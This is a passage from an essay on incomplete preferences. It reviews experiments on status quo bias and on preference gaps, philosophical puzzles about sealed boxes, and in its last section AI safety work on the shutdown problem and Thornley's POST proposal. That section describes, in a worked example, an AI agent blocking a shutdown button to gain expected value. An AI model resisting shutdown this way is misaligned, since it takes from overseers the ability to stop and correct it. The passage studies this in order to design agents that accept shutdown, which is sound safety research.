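| Indifference | swaps | keeps it or swaps | won't pay | accepts only at an exact tie |
| Cost of switching | refuses if the bonus is below the cost | keeps it unless the other is much better | won't pay unless swapping gets easier | accepts only at an exact tie |
| Loss aversion | refuses if the bonus doesn't offset the loss | keeps it | won't pay | accepts only at an exact tie |
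| Lack of attention or evidence | may not notice | keeps it | may pay if evidence is coming | no clear prediction |

The last column assumes that the person holds neither pizza, because someone with a gap who already held mushroom and followed the status quo rule would refuse the coin toss too. A coin toss between mushroom and pepperoni is no clearer an improvement on mushroom than pepperoni is.

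The last two columns also need extra assumptions. A person with a gap has no reason to pay for a delay unless they expect to make up their mind later, and they need not leave the decision to chance.

### Evidence that people keep what they have

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named the tendency to keep the current state in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In one of their questionnaires, people decided how to invest an inheritance. Some were told they had inherited cash, and others that much of the money was already in a particular investment. More people chose an investment when it was the status quo, although they were told that the taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. This counts against a monetary cost of switching, but it doesn't rule out a gap, indifference or loss aversion, and nobody had real money at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also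 found that long-serving Harvard staff were less likely than new staff to choose recently introduced health plans. These were real choices, but switching plans took paperwork, and many people may never have reconsidered their plan.

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran the best-known experiments in 1990. They gave mugs to a random half of 44 students and let everyone trade. About half of the 22 mugs should therefore have changed hands, but no more than four did in any round. The median owner asked for $5.25, while the median buyer offered less than $3. The same students traded tokens with a fixed cash value about as often as theory predicts, so the trouble of trading can't explain why so few mugs changed hands.

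In a later version, a third group could choose between receiving a mug and receiving money. These choosers faced the same final outcomes as the sellers but didn't start with a mug. The median seller wanted $7.12, the median chooser $3.12, and the median buyer would pay $2.87. Complete and path-independent preferences don't allow such a large difference between sellers and choosers. Loss aversion predicts it, since only the sellers have to give up a mug. A gap between a mug and any sum from about $3 to $7 could also explain it, because a chooser with that gap could settle on any price within the range. But choosers with that gap could also have asked for $6, so the result supports loss aversion more strongly.

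Knetsch had already tested the swap in both directions in 1989. Of the people who started with a mug, 89% kept it when offered a chocolate bar in exchange, and 90% of those who started with a chocolate bar kept it when offered a mug. Of those who started with neither, 56% chose the mug. The pizza agent also refuses to swap in either direction, but Knetsch tested each direction on different people, so the experiment doesn't show that any one person would have refused both swaps.

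Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that much of the difference between buying and selling prices comes from the experimental procedures. People may misunderstand how the experimenter will use their answers and haggle, asking for more than they would accept and offering less than they would pay. When Plott and Zeiler gave people training, paid practice and anonymity, the difference for mugs disappeared. Learning how a pricing procedure works probably wouldn't remove a real gap between a mug and money, so their result is evidence against both gaps and loss aversion for mugs. But Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden found in 2011 that a difference remained for lottery tickets even with these procedures. Lottery tickets may be a better place to look for gaps, because people can be unsure both how likely they are to win and how much risk they want to take.

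### Why a forced choice can't reveal a gap

Most experiments make people pick one of two options, so a gap looks like either a complete ranking or a mistake. Suppose someone has a gap between mushroom and pepperoni that a penny doesn't close, and they have to choose from each pair among mushroom, pepperoni, and pepperoni plus a penny. If they choose mushroom both times it appears, their choices fit a utility function. They might instead choose pepperoni over mushroom, but mushroom over pepperoni plus a penny. Since they also choose pepperoni plus a penny over pepperoni, their choices then form a cycle, but someone with complete preferences could produce the same cycle by making one mistake.

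Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, notes that we can infer preferences directly from choices if we assume that the preferences are complete. Without that assumption, each choice also depends on what the person does when they have no preference. Qiu (2016), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, models people who try to fill the gaps in their preferences. If people do this before answering, we can learn from a forced choice how they filled a gap, but not that the gap existed. To detect a gap, an experimenter has to let people do something other than choose.

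To tell a gap from indifference, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people choose between lotteries and sure sums of money, or pay a small cost to postpone the choice to a later session. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, but some people did. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are significantly incomplete. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, reply that this conclusion assumes a link between having a gap and wanting to keep one's options open. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that people might postpone because their preferences are unstable or because they want to learn more. Someone who pays to wait is therefore not indifferent, but may lack evidence rather than have a gap.

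*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compares people who had to choose with people who could defer at a cost. The second group's choices were more consistent when they did choose. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of those who sometimes deferred better than utility maximization did. But some people who had to choose seemed to learn what they wanted by thinking about it, which suggests that the difference between the groups shrinks with practice and that some of the gaps in preferences may have been temporary.

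Experimenters can also let people pick more than one option, as in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021). A person who ranks two options equal can then pick both, which separates indifference from a forced pick. The choices of nearly 60% of subjects fit well with three models that allow for indifference, gaps or both. Most of those subjects were indifferent between some options, so an experimenter who interprets every failure to choose as a gap will count too many gaps.

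### Letting a coin decide

Cettolin and Riedl asked 55 students in Maastricht to make 21 choices between two urns, with a prize of €15 for drawing the right colour. Students knew the contents of Urn A, which varied across the choices from 100 red balls to none in steps of five. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. In each choice, students could also say they were indifferent, and a fair random device would then pick an urn for them.

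Someone who assigns a single probability to drawing red from Urn B can be exactly indifferent in at most one of the 21 cases. If the ticket agent's event is drawing red from Urn B, with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent has a gap in the five cases where Urn A holds 40 to 60 red balls. Cettolin and Riedl excluded students who made clearly bad choices in the first or last case, which left 35. Of these, 48% let the device choose at least twice, and most of them did so in consecutive cases.

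These students might have been careless, or unable to notice small differences in value. To check this, Cettolin and Riedl replaced Urn B with a guaranteed €7.50 for a new group. Of the 40 students they kept in the analysis, 90% used the device at most once, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

They also repeated the original experiment with a prize of €20 for Urn B. If the ticket agent's utility is linear in money, its gap should now run from about 53 red balls to 80, covering six cases instead of five and including higher chances of winning. The students did use the device at higher winning probabilities. They also used it more often, 2.6 times on average instead of 2.1, but this increase wasn't statistically significant.

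Nobody started with either urn, so loss aversion about a possession and the cost of switching can't explain these results. But someone with complete preferences might like the device because it hedges between known and unknown odds. *Ranges of Randomization*, by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, concludes that a preference for randomizing is common and describes it as going well beyond cases of exact indifference.

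*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), the published version of the study, reports a further experiment designed to separate the two explanations. Of the people who used the device repeatedly, about half behaved as if they had gaps, a third as if they liked randomizing, and the rest in a way that fits either explanation. About half of all participants used the device repeatedly, so about a quarter of all participants would have behaved as if they had gaps. The separation assumes that someone with complete preferences who randomizes would pay something to do so, and Halevy and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on that assumption.

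### Letting people say they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tested for gaps more directly. Their 639 online participants compared gambles that paid one sum if the Merriam-Webster word of the day was a verb and another if it wasn't. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know.

Even someone who is sure that the chance of a verb is one third can have a gap here. Suppose one gamble pays $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise, and another pays $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. The first pays more on average, $10 against $9.67, but someone whose utility is the logarithm of the payment prefers the second. A person who isn't sure how much they dislike risk could have a gap between the two gambles.

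To give participants a reason to answer honestly, Nielsen and Rigotti told them that an algorithm would use their rankings to choose between two other gambles for them, and would ignore any pair they said they couldn't rank. Halevy and colleagues object that this doesn't make honest answers optimal in theory, and that someone who prefers a coin toss to either gamble has no way to give the algorithm that information.

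Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they gave this answer in only about 3% of comparisons. They didn't seem to confuse not knowing with indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and less than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to say they didn't know when the gambles were very different, and to rank them the same when they were more similar.

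Nielsen and Rigotti then withheld information from 200 new participants. When two gambles each paid $14 in one case and different unknown sums in the other, 36% said they didn't know how to rank them, compared with only 3% when both gambles had the same unknown sum. So people gave this answer much more often when the missing information mattered to the ranking.

Again, participants didn't start with either gamble, so a cost of switching or loss aversion about possessions can't explain the results. But some participants may have answered "I don't know" because they hadn't worked out the answer.

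Uncertain beliefs seem to explain few of the gaps. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% said at least once that they couldn't rank a pair, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants exact probabilities, the figure was 37%. They concluded that most of the gaps come from uncertainty about how much risk to take. This is compatible with Cettolin and Riedl's second experiment, in which students who knew the odds rarely used the device more than once. If people have gaps in 3% of comparisons, we should expect fewer than one gap in a series of 21.

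The same participants also compared all the gambles without the options to answer "the same" or "don't know". They violated transitivity much more often, and their earlier use of those answers could explain about a third of these violations. They also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had expressed when they had all four options, and 95% of participants reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals may reveal gaps that people don't know they have.

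This last figure is weak evidence, because each person had so many chances to contradict themselves. If someone expresses 45 strict preferences and has an independent 7% chance of slipping on each, the chance of at least one reversal is about 96%. Nielsen and Rigotti find that reversals were most common for the pairs that other people said they couldn't rank, which random slips wouldn't explain. But people might slip more often on difficult pairs, so I trust the 39% more than the 95%.

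### Choices that complete preferences can't explain

Halevy and colleagues worked out which choices someone with complete preferences could make, even if that person likes to hedge, and looked for choices that such a person could not make. They asked 218 students in Toronto to bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone prefers more money to less, so any gap in the students' preferences must come from uncertainty about the shapes.

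For each shape, students compared a bet on it with lotteries that paid the same prize with a known probability r. They reported an interval of probabilities. If r was below the interval, they got the bet, if r was above it, they got the lottery, and if r was inside it, they got a coin toss between the two.

Suppose someone reports an interval from 0.45 to 0.55 for both shapes. At r = 0.54, they choose a coin toss between the lottery and a bet on the left shape instead of the lottery alone. They do the same for the right shape. If their preferences are complete, they must rank each coin toss at least as high as the lottery. The test assumes that their preferences are also convex, meaning that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two. An even mixture of the coin tosses must then be at least as good as the lottery.

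But half of this mixture consists of equal bets on left and right, which win with probability 0.5 whichever shape is larger. The other half is the lottery, which wins with probability 0.54, so the mixture wins with probability (0.54 + 0.5)/2 = 0.52. This person would therefore have to rank a 52% chance of the prize at least as high as a 54% chance. Someone with a gap avoids the contradiction, because choosing the coin toss doesn't commit them to ranking it at least as high as the lottery.

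Students completed 12 rounds each. In 53% of rounds they behaved as if they had a single probability, and in 41% they reported an interval for at least one shape. No complete and convex preferences could explain 43% of the rounds with intervals. (The test also assumes a weak form of transitivity, and that students treated each question separately.)

Students could also randomize between betting on the left shape and betting on the right, and they did so in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases, and a taste for hedging could explain another 38%. The remaining 30% fitted neither explanation, and Halevy and colleagues attribute them to incomplete preferences. They consider 30% a lower bound, because someone with gaps can also make choices that complete preferences would explain.

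Two pairs of shapes show the difference between a gap and indifference well. One was a pair of squares, and the other was a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas. Students picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But half of them gave both bets a probability of exactly 0.5 for the squares, compared with 18% for the rectangles. They reported intervals 32% of the time for the squares and 54% for the rectangles. Squares can be compared by a single length, while comparing rectangles means weighing height against width. A gap seems more likely when one option is ahead in one respect and behind in another, even if the decision is no harder to get right.

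This is the strongest of these experiments, because it rules out indifference and a very broad class of preferences for hedging. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, since students who did well on a quiz about the rules gave similar results. Someone could still reject convexity instead of completeness, but would then need to explain in another way why people choose to randomize so often.

### Whether gaps cause the refusals

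People in the experiments with urns, words and shapes did not start with anything they could keep or swap, so the results suggest that some people have gaps in their preferences, but not that these gaps make people refuse to swap.

In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, Sautua (2017) ran a test in which one of two gambles was the status quo, and compared two reasons for keeping it. One is indecision because the odds are unknown, as in Bewley's theory. The other is regret aversion, the fear of giving up a gamble that then wins. Regret aversion doesn't require a gap, because a complete ranking can take expected regret into account.

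Sautua varied the conditions between groups to separate these effects and found them equally important. Gaps therefore seem to cause some refusals, but a person who refuses to swap lottery tickets may have no gap. The result also doesn't necessarily apply to pizzas or mugs, where the person knows exactly what they would get.

### Measuring the width of a gap

A gap in a person's preferences may be narrow enough for a dollar to close or too wide for a thousand dollars to close. Karni and Vierø (2020) propose measures of this width in *Comparative Incompleteness*.

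To measure incompleteness of beliefs, researchers can compare a bet on an event with lotteries that have the same prizes but known chances of winning. They then take the difference between the highest and lowest chances at which the person prefers neither the bet nor the lottery. For the ticket agent, this is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. To measure incompleteness of tastes, they can compare a lottery with sums of money in the same way. A third measure compares the original bet with sums of money, so it covers both beliefs and tastes.

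Suppose an agent is unsure whether its utility is equal to money or to the square root of money. If it is offered a 50% chance of 100 or a sure sum between 25 and 50, it prefers neither, so its taste measure is 25. If it also has the ticket agent's probabilities, the ticket is worth between 16 and 60 to it. Its overall measure is then 44, compared with 20 from the ticket agent's beliefs alone. An indifferent agent scores zero on every measure, because a single chance or sum separates the options it prefers from those it doesn't.

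Karni and Vierø also show that in a simple investment problem, an agent whose preferences are more incomplete by these measures is harder to predict and responds less to price changes. For small risks, they find that the taste measure depends on how far apart the agent's possible levels of risk aversion are, and that it shrinks quickly as the risk gets smaller. This may be one reason Nielsen and Rigotti found so few gaps between gambles for a few dollars.

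To use these measures, we have to ask about options the person doesn't already hold. Otherwise, loss aversion or a cost of switching would also produce a range of prices at which they refuse to trade, and we would mistake it for a gap.

Even then, different ways of measuring a gap can give different results. When Halevy and colleagues' students reported an interval, it averaged about 27 percentage points wide. Nielsen and Rigotti simply asked participants who were unsure of their beliefs for a range, which averaged 19 points. But people who gave wider ranges were hardly more likely to say they couldn't rank two gambles. The uncertainty people report may therefore be a poor guide to where their preferences are incomplete.

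## Whether gaps between outcomes carry over to gambles

So far, the agent has mostly turned down pizzas it could see, but offers can also come in sealed boxes. A gap between two pizzas doesn't settle what to do when the agent doesn't know which one it would get. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) starts from such a gap between two items. Putting them in boxes produces a puzzle philosophers call opaque sweetening.

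### Two sealed boxes

Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two boxes gets a mushroom pizza and which gets a pepperoni one, then adds a penny to the right-hand box. (In Hare's version, it is a dollar.) The agent knows where the penny is, but not how the coin landed.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | mushroom and a penny | pepperoni and a penny |
| Left box | pepperoni | mushroom |

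Suppose the agent has the left box and can swap it for the right one. May it keep what it has?

Our committee says no. Its members value their favourite topping at 2, the other at 1, and a penny at 0.01, so the left box is worth 1.5 to each of them and the right box 1.51. The exact numbers don't matter. Under any utility function u that fits the agent's preferences, the right box is better by

½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)],

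where A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and the plus sign is the penny. Both brackets are positive. If the agent prefers whatever all its utility functions favour, as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, it has to swap.

But suppose the agent could look inside the boxes. If the coin landed heads, it would find pepperoni in its own box and mushroom with a penny in the other, and it would refuse to swap. It would also refuse if the coin landed tails. Statewise maximality is the principle that an agent need not prefer one gamble to another if, however things turn out, it need not prefer the first gamble's result to the second's. By this principle, the agent may keep the left box.

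### Hare's case for swapping

Hare saw strong arguments on both sides but leaned towards swapping. He proposed a rule called prospectism, under which an agent may choose an option exactly when that option has the highest expected utility on some completion of the agent's preferences. The left box doesn't have the highest expected utility on any completion, so under prospectism the agent may not choose it.

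Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, reject prospectism. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an agent may choose any option that, in every state of the world, turns out no worse than the alternatives. They spend much of the paper replying to two of Hare's arguments.

One argument is that the penny is a reason to take the right box, and the agent knows of no reason to take the left one. Bales and colleagues answer with a story about a person who has lost everything in a fire. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It also adds a dollar to the right box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to both boxes.

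| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | suit voucher, suit, dollar | casual voucher, dollar |
| Left box | casual voucher, suit | suit voucher |

This person wants a suit for work and casual clothes for everything else, so they greatly prefer the casual voucher with a suit to anything that includes the suit voucher. They should take the left box. Yet each box gives the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has the dollar. If we counted the items separately, we would wrongly tell them to take the right box.

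A suit is worth more alongside one voucher than the other, so the story shows that we have to evaluate whole outcomes. Prospectism already assigns utilities to whole outcomes, so the story doesn't count against it. In the pizza case, a penny is worth having with either pizza.

Hare's other argument uses a single box. A coin toss determines whether it contains mushroom or pepperoni, and the agent can take it with or without a penny. The agent should obviously take the penny. Its chances of getting each outcome are the same as in the choice between two boxes, so if only those chances matter, it should take the right-hand box there too.

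Bales and colleagues reply that the penny in the single box is worth taking whatever the odds, even if the box contains mushroom only when a die lands on six. But if a die decides in the same way whether the right box contains mushroom, the agent may keep the left box under prospectism. They take this mismatch as a sign that our intuition about the single box comes from comparing outcomes state by state rather than from comparing chances.

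This objection seems weaker than it looks. When the odds are uneven, the left box has mushroom five times out of six, so the mushroom lover has a good reason to keep it. With a single box, the agent has no such reason, because it gets the same pizza either way.

Few refusals to swap are in dispute in this example. Let q be the probability that the right box contains the mushroom pizza. The mushroom lover gains by swapping if q is above 0.495, and the pepperoni lover gains if q is below 0.505, so the committee has to swap only when q is between those figures. A bonus worth 0.5 to each member would widen the range to between 0.25 and 0.75. If we count every completion of the agent's preferences, as prospectism does, the agent must swap only when q is exactly one half.

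### What a better-informed agent would prefer

The main argument for keeping the left box is that the agent already knows it wouldn't prefer the right box if it could see inside, so it may defer to its better-informed self and not prefer the right box now.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Tomi Francis and Johan Gustafsson reply that we can't always defer to our better-informed selves. Suppose you can pay 6 to bet on either heads or tails on a fair coin, and a winning bet pays 10. You know that if you saw how the coin landed, you would prefer one of the bets to not betting. But each bet loses 1 on average, so you shouldn't bet if you care only about the average.

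They also consider the argument that gambles matter only because of the outcomes they lead to. The right box can't give the agent anything it prefers to what is in the left one, so a preference for the right box would seem to serve no purpose. This treats a state as neutral whenever the agent has no preference between the two outcomes. But then the states in which it does have a preference should decide the matter, and that leads to trouble. Take three gambles that depend on which of three equally likely states occurs:

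| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | mushroom and a penny | pepperoni | mushroom |
| Second gamble | mushroom | mushroom and a penny | pepperoni |
| Third gamble | pepperoni | mushroom | mushroom and a penny |

The agent prefers the first gamble to the second because the first is better in state 1 and the agent has a gap between their outcomes in the other two states. For the same reason, it prefers the second to the third and the third to the first. The status quo rule doesn't protect the agent here, because each swap gives it something it strictly prefers, as with the job candidate and the dean.

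Competitiveness doesn't lead to this cycle, because it only permits the swaps, so an agent that accepts it can keep the gamble it has. But Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle attractive, which requires an agent to choose a competitive option if some options are competitive and others aren't. This principle requires each swap in the cycle when the agent faces the gambles in pairs. Someone who wants to accept only Competitiveness needs a reason for it that doesn't also support the stronger principle.

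Francis and Gustafsson think we should look instead at what makes the outcomes preferable. Suppose a coin decides whether you become a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which is more fulfilling. You are offered a swap of which career goes with heads and which with tails, plus an extra dollar of salary whichever way the coin lands. Taking the offer doesn't change your chance of a fulfilling career, but it improves your prospects for money. This argument is close to Hare's first, so it works only if the dollar is worth having in either career.

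### Turning the coin over

Their direct argument against statewise maximality assumes transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which is that we can compare two gambles while ignoring any states in which they give the same outcome. The argument doesn't require counting considerations.

Without the penny in the right box, the boxes differ only in which pizza goes with heads and which with tails. Putting the penny back makes the right box better in both states. If the agent was indifferent between the boxes without the penny, then by transitivity it now prefers the right box. So the question is whether the agent must be indifferent between the boxes when neither has a penny.

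Francis and Gustafsson argue that it must, and we can follow their proof using plain cheese. The agent has no gap between cheese and mushroom. It should therefore be indifferent between getting mushroom on heads and cheese on tails, and getting them the other way round. The same is true of cheese and pepperoni. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
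|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | mushroom | pepperoni | cheese |
| Gamble 2 | cheese | pepperoni | mushroom |
| Gamble 3 | pepperoni | cheese | mushroom |
| Gamble 4 | pepperoni | mushroom | cheese |

Each gamble after the first is the previous one with cheese and one other pizza swapped, and the remaining state unchanged. By the sure-thing principle, the agent is indifferent at every step, so by transitivity it is indifferent between the first gamble and the last. Both give cheese in state 3. If we ignore that state, the two gambles differ only in that mushroom and pepperoni have switched states, which is the comparison we wanted.

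Someone who wants to keep the left box can reject the sure-thing principle. Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin (2017), in *Incomplete Variational Preferences*, point out that the usual arguments for it assume that people can rank all possible choices, including ones they will never face. That assumption is harder to justify once we allow gaps. They think allowing gaps makes transitivity more appealing for an individual, who no longer has to rank options that are hard to compare. *Hard Choices Made Harder*, by Ryan Doody, extends Hare's puzzle to a more general result, that no decision theory that allows gaps can satisfy all of several plausible constraints.

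### A gamble preferred to everything it might give

Negative Dominance, a weaker principle than statewise maximality, might still protect some refusals. Under this principle, an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second, whether or not the two outcomes occur in the same state. The right box might contain mushroom with a penny and the left plain mushroom, so Negative Dominance allows the agent to prefer the right box.

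Our committee violates even this principle. Suppose it has an olive pizza, which each member values at 1.4. The pepperoni lover would object to swapping it for mushroom, and the mushroom lover would object to swapping it for pepperoni. But a sealed box with an equal chance of holding either is worth 1.5 to each of them, so they swap the olive pizza for the box. They agree only because they don't know which pizza is in it, much as John and David would sign their contract only before they knew which pizza they had.

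Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives the example of a consumer who would like more apples and more oranges but can't always trade one off against the other. One swap would gain them four apples and lose them two oranges, and another would gain them four oranges and lose them two apples. They have no preference between either swap and what they have. A coin toss between the swaps gains one apple and one orange on average, and the consumer would certainly want that gain if it were guaranteed. But the toss will give them one of the two swaps, and they prefer neither to what they have.

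Lederman shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, given some natural constraints on how people with gaps trade off different goods. Independence is the axiom behind both Bewley's theory and the committees of Dubra and colleagues. Lederman develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. The theory is also consistent with stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers.

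Francis and Gustafsson also reject Negative Dominance. In their example, a job comes with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. You can swap this package for a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. If you value money and holidays linearly, you would presumably prefer the first package, because the coin toss averages only $150,000 and 30 days. But you might not prefer it to getting either of the other packages for certain. The lack of an overall preference between two packages doesn't show how much better one is in one respect and how much worse it is in the other.

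This seems a good reason for an agent that, like our committee, knows how it would trade off chances of different outcomes. It is less persuasive for an agent that doesn't know this, because it has no obvious reason to average the salaries and the holidays.

The table shows what each approach implies for an agent that follows the status quo rule.

| Approach | May it keep the left box? | May it keep the olive pizza when offered the sealed box? |
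|---|---|---|
| Statewise maximality | yes | yes |
| Stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance | no | yes |
| Unanimity of every utility function that fits its ranking of pizzas | no | yes |
| Unanimity of our committee's two members | no | no |

The third approach allows the agent to keep the olive pizza because some completion puts olive above both mushroom and pepperoni. But an agent that counts every utility function fitting its ranking of outcomes that are certain will have gaps between many gambles, including many that involve only money. For example, it might not prefer 60 for certain to an even chance of 100 or nothing.

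### The dominance argument against incompleteness

We can also use Negative Dominance to argue that there are no gaps between outcomes. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears apply it in *Share the Sugar* (2024) to what is better for people and what is better overall, rather than to one agent's preferences. They have since revised the paper as *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*.

The second principle is Personal Good. Suppose that a choice between two lotteries doesn't affect anyone's chance of existing. If one lottery gives some people better prospects than the other, and everyone else equally good prospects, it is better overall. Here, one prospect is better than another for a person if it stochastically dominates the other, so the principle doesn't depend on any particular attitude to risk.

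The smallest example involves two people and a coin. Suppose an artist's life (A) and a banker's life (B) are incomparable, and remain so if the artist earns slightly more (A+). Each pair below lists the first person's life and then the second's.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | (A, B) | (B, A) |
| Lottery 2 | (A+, A) | (B, B) |

Under either lottery, each person has an even chance of becoming an artist or a banker. The only difference in their prospects is that the first person earns more as an artist under Lottery 2, so by Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better.

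But neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either outcome of Lottery 1. (B, B) and (A, B) differ only in the first person's life, and the two possible lives are incomparable, so it seems that the outcomes are too. By the same reasoning, (A, A) is incomparable with both outcomes of Lottery 1, and a small enough raise for one artist shouldn't change that. So by Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better. If we accept both principles and these assumptions about outcomes, A and B can't be incomparable.

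One might object that (A+, A) is better than (A, B) because it is better for the first person and not worse for the second. Tarsney and colleagues reply that this reasoning leads to cycles. If bankers can also get a small raise (B+), then (A+, A) would be better than (A, B+), which would be better than (B+, B), which would be better than (B, A+), which would be better than (A+, A).

The argument extends from pairs of people to pairs of groups, so it applies to many views on which outcomes are incomparable because, say, one has more total welfare and the other more equality. It also applies to the view that adding someone to the population makes an outcome incomparable with the original, since replacing the banker's life with nonexistence produces the same conflict.

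### What a defender of gaps can give up

Some people already reject Personal Good because they care about equality. They might prefer a coin toss that leaves two people either both well off or both badly off to a toss that always leaves one person well off and the other badly off, even if the second toss gives each person slightly better prospects. Someone might also doubt that a chance of a good life benefits a person who doesn't end up having a good life. Tarsney and colleagues see no obvious connection between these reasons and incomparability.

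Tarsney and colleagues think it is more natural for a defender of gaps to give up Negative Dominance. The overall value of an outcome may be only a summary of how well each person's life goes, in which case a principle based only on overall value can miss something. A weaker principle, which keeps some of the appeal of Negative Dominance, requires only that on every acceptable completion of the rankings, some outcome of the better lottery beats some outcome of the other. The winning outcome can differ between completions. If a completion ranks the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, (A+, A) beats both outcomes of Lottery 1. If it ranks the banker's life higher, (B, B) beats them both. Lottery 2 can then be better even though the gap remains. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when the number of outcomes is finite, this principle avoids all the conflicts they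 find.

A lottery over an endless series of possible populations gives another reason to doubt that both original principles are always true. Each population contains everyone from the one before, all now with good lives, plus new people with bad lives, who outnumber the rest by one. Each population is two thirds as likely as the one before, so each person has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist. A second lottery swaps the good and bad lives. Personal Good ranks the first lottery above the second, but if we add up everyone's welfare, every outcome of the second is better than every outcome of the first. The principles therefore conflict even when everything can be compared.

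It also seems odd to use principles about lotteries to decide whether an artist's life is comparable with a banker's. We would expect to decide that first and then look for principles that fit the answer.

Someone who defends keeping the left box by statewise maximality can't give up Negative Dominance, because statewise maximality implies it. But they do have a reason to reject Personal Good. In the example, the second person gets A on heads and B on tails under Lottery 2, and the reverse under Lottery 1. We can count these prospects as equally good only if we assume that it doesn't matter which incomparable life goes with which side of the coin, and someone who keeps the left box already denies this.

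## Whether gaps can make an AI system accept being shut down

Much of the recent writing about gaps comes from AI researchers who want AI systems to accept being shut down. If a system expects to achieve more by running longer, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing that reason by training the system to have no preference about how long it runs.

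### A button on a knife edge

Suppose an AI agent knows that people may press a button that shuts it down. The chance of shutdown is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it blocks the button, and 90% if it tries to press the button. If it values carrying on at 10 and stopping at 8, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 9, blocking it 9.8, and trying to press it 8.2, so the agent blocks the button. If we swap the two values, the agent tries to press it.

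Thornley proved in 2024 that agents behave this way even if we don't assume they have a utility function. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the theorem's assumptions. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes more, and it is indifferent to shifts in probability between gambles it ranks equal. It also predicts its own later choices, and whether it has touched the button doesn't matter to it in itself.

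This theorem doesn't cover an agent with no preference between carrying on and stopping. But if preferences are complete, that agent must be exactly indifferent, and any small improvement to either option ends the indifference. An agent that makes paperclips might leave the shutdown button alone today and guard it tomorrow because it has found a way to make one more paperclip if it keeps running. Two theorems that assume completeness, one by Nate Soares and colleagues from 2015 and another of Thornley's from 2024, imply that agents will rarely lack a preference about when they stop.

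Running and being stopped play the same role here as the two pizzas in the small-improvement test. An agent with a gap between them could leave the button alone both before and after one of them is slightly improved.

### Lives of the same length

Thornley calls an agent's possible life, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. Under his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. A paperclip maker might prefer a one-day life with five paperclips to a one-day life with four, but have no preference between either of these and a two-day life with a thousand.

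A hundred dollars might close the pizza agent's gap, but no improvement to the longer life, however large, makes a POST-agent prefer it to the shorter one. If the agent can also compare all lives of the same length, the lives of each length form one of the separate classes in Petersen's theorem, so trammelling can't eliminate the agent's choice between lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X from the pair, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. A POST-agent choosing between running for a short time and running for a long time will therefore sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. Under the status quo rule, it would stay on its present course instead. Thornley objects that some sets of options have no obvious status quo. The choice of status quo also matters when there is a shutdown button. If the status quo is that people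 are free to press the button, the agent doesn't interfere with it, but if the status quo is that the agent is running, it might refuse to stop.

An agent that resisted shutdown at random would also be dangerous. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never sure how long it will run. If it gave some length no chance, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would accept absurd bets against that length. Resisting shutdown might give the agent a 1% chance of stopping after one day and a 99% chance of stopping after two, while accepting shutdown reverses these figures. Both options then have the same possible lengths, so POST by itself doesn't determine how the agent ranks them.

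### Why a neutral agent leaves the button alone

Suppose resisting shutdown costs the paperclip maker one paperclip. The table shows its total output and the chance of each length.

| | Stops after one day | Stops after two days |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) |

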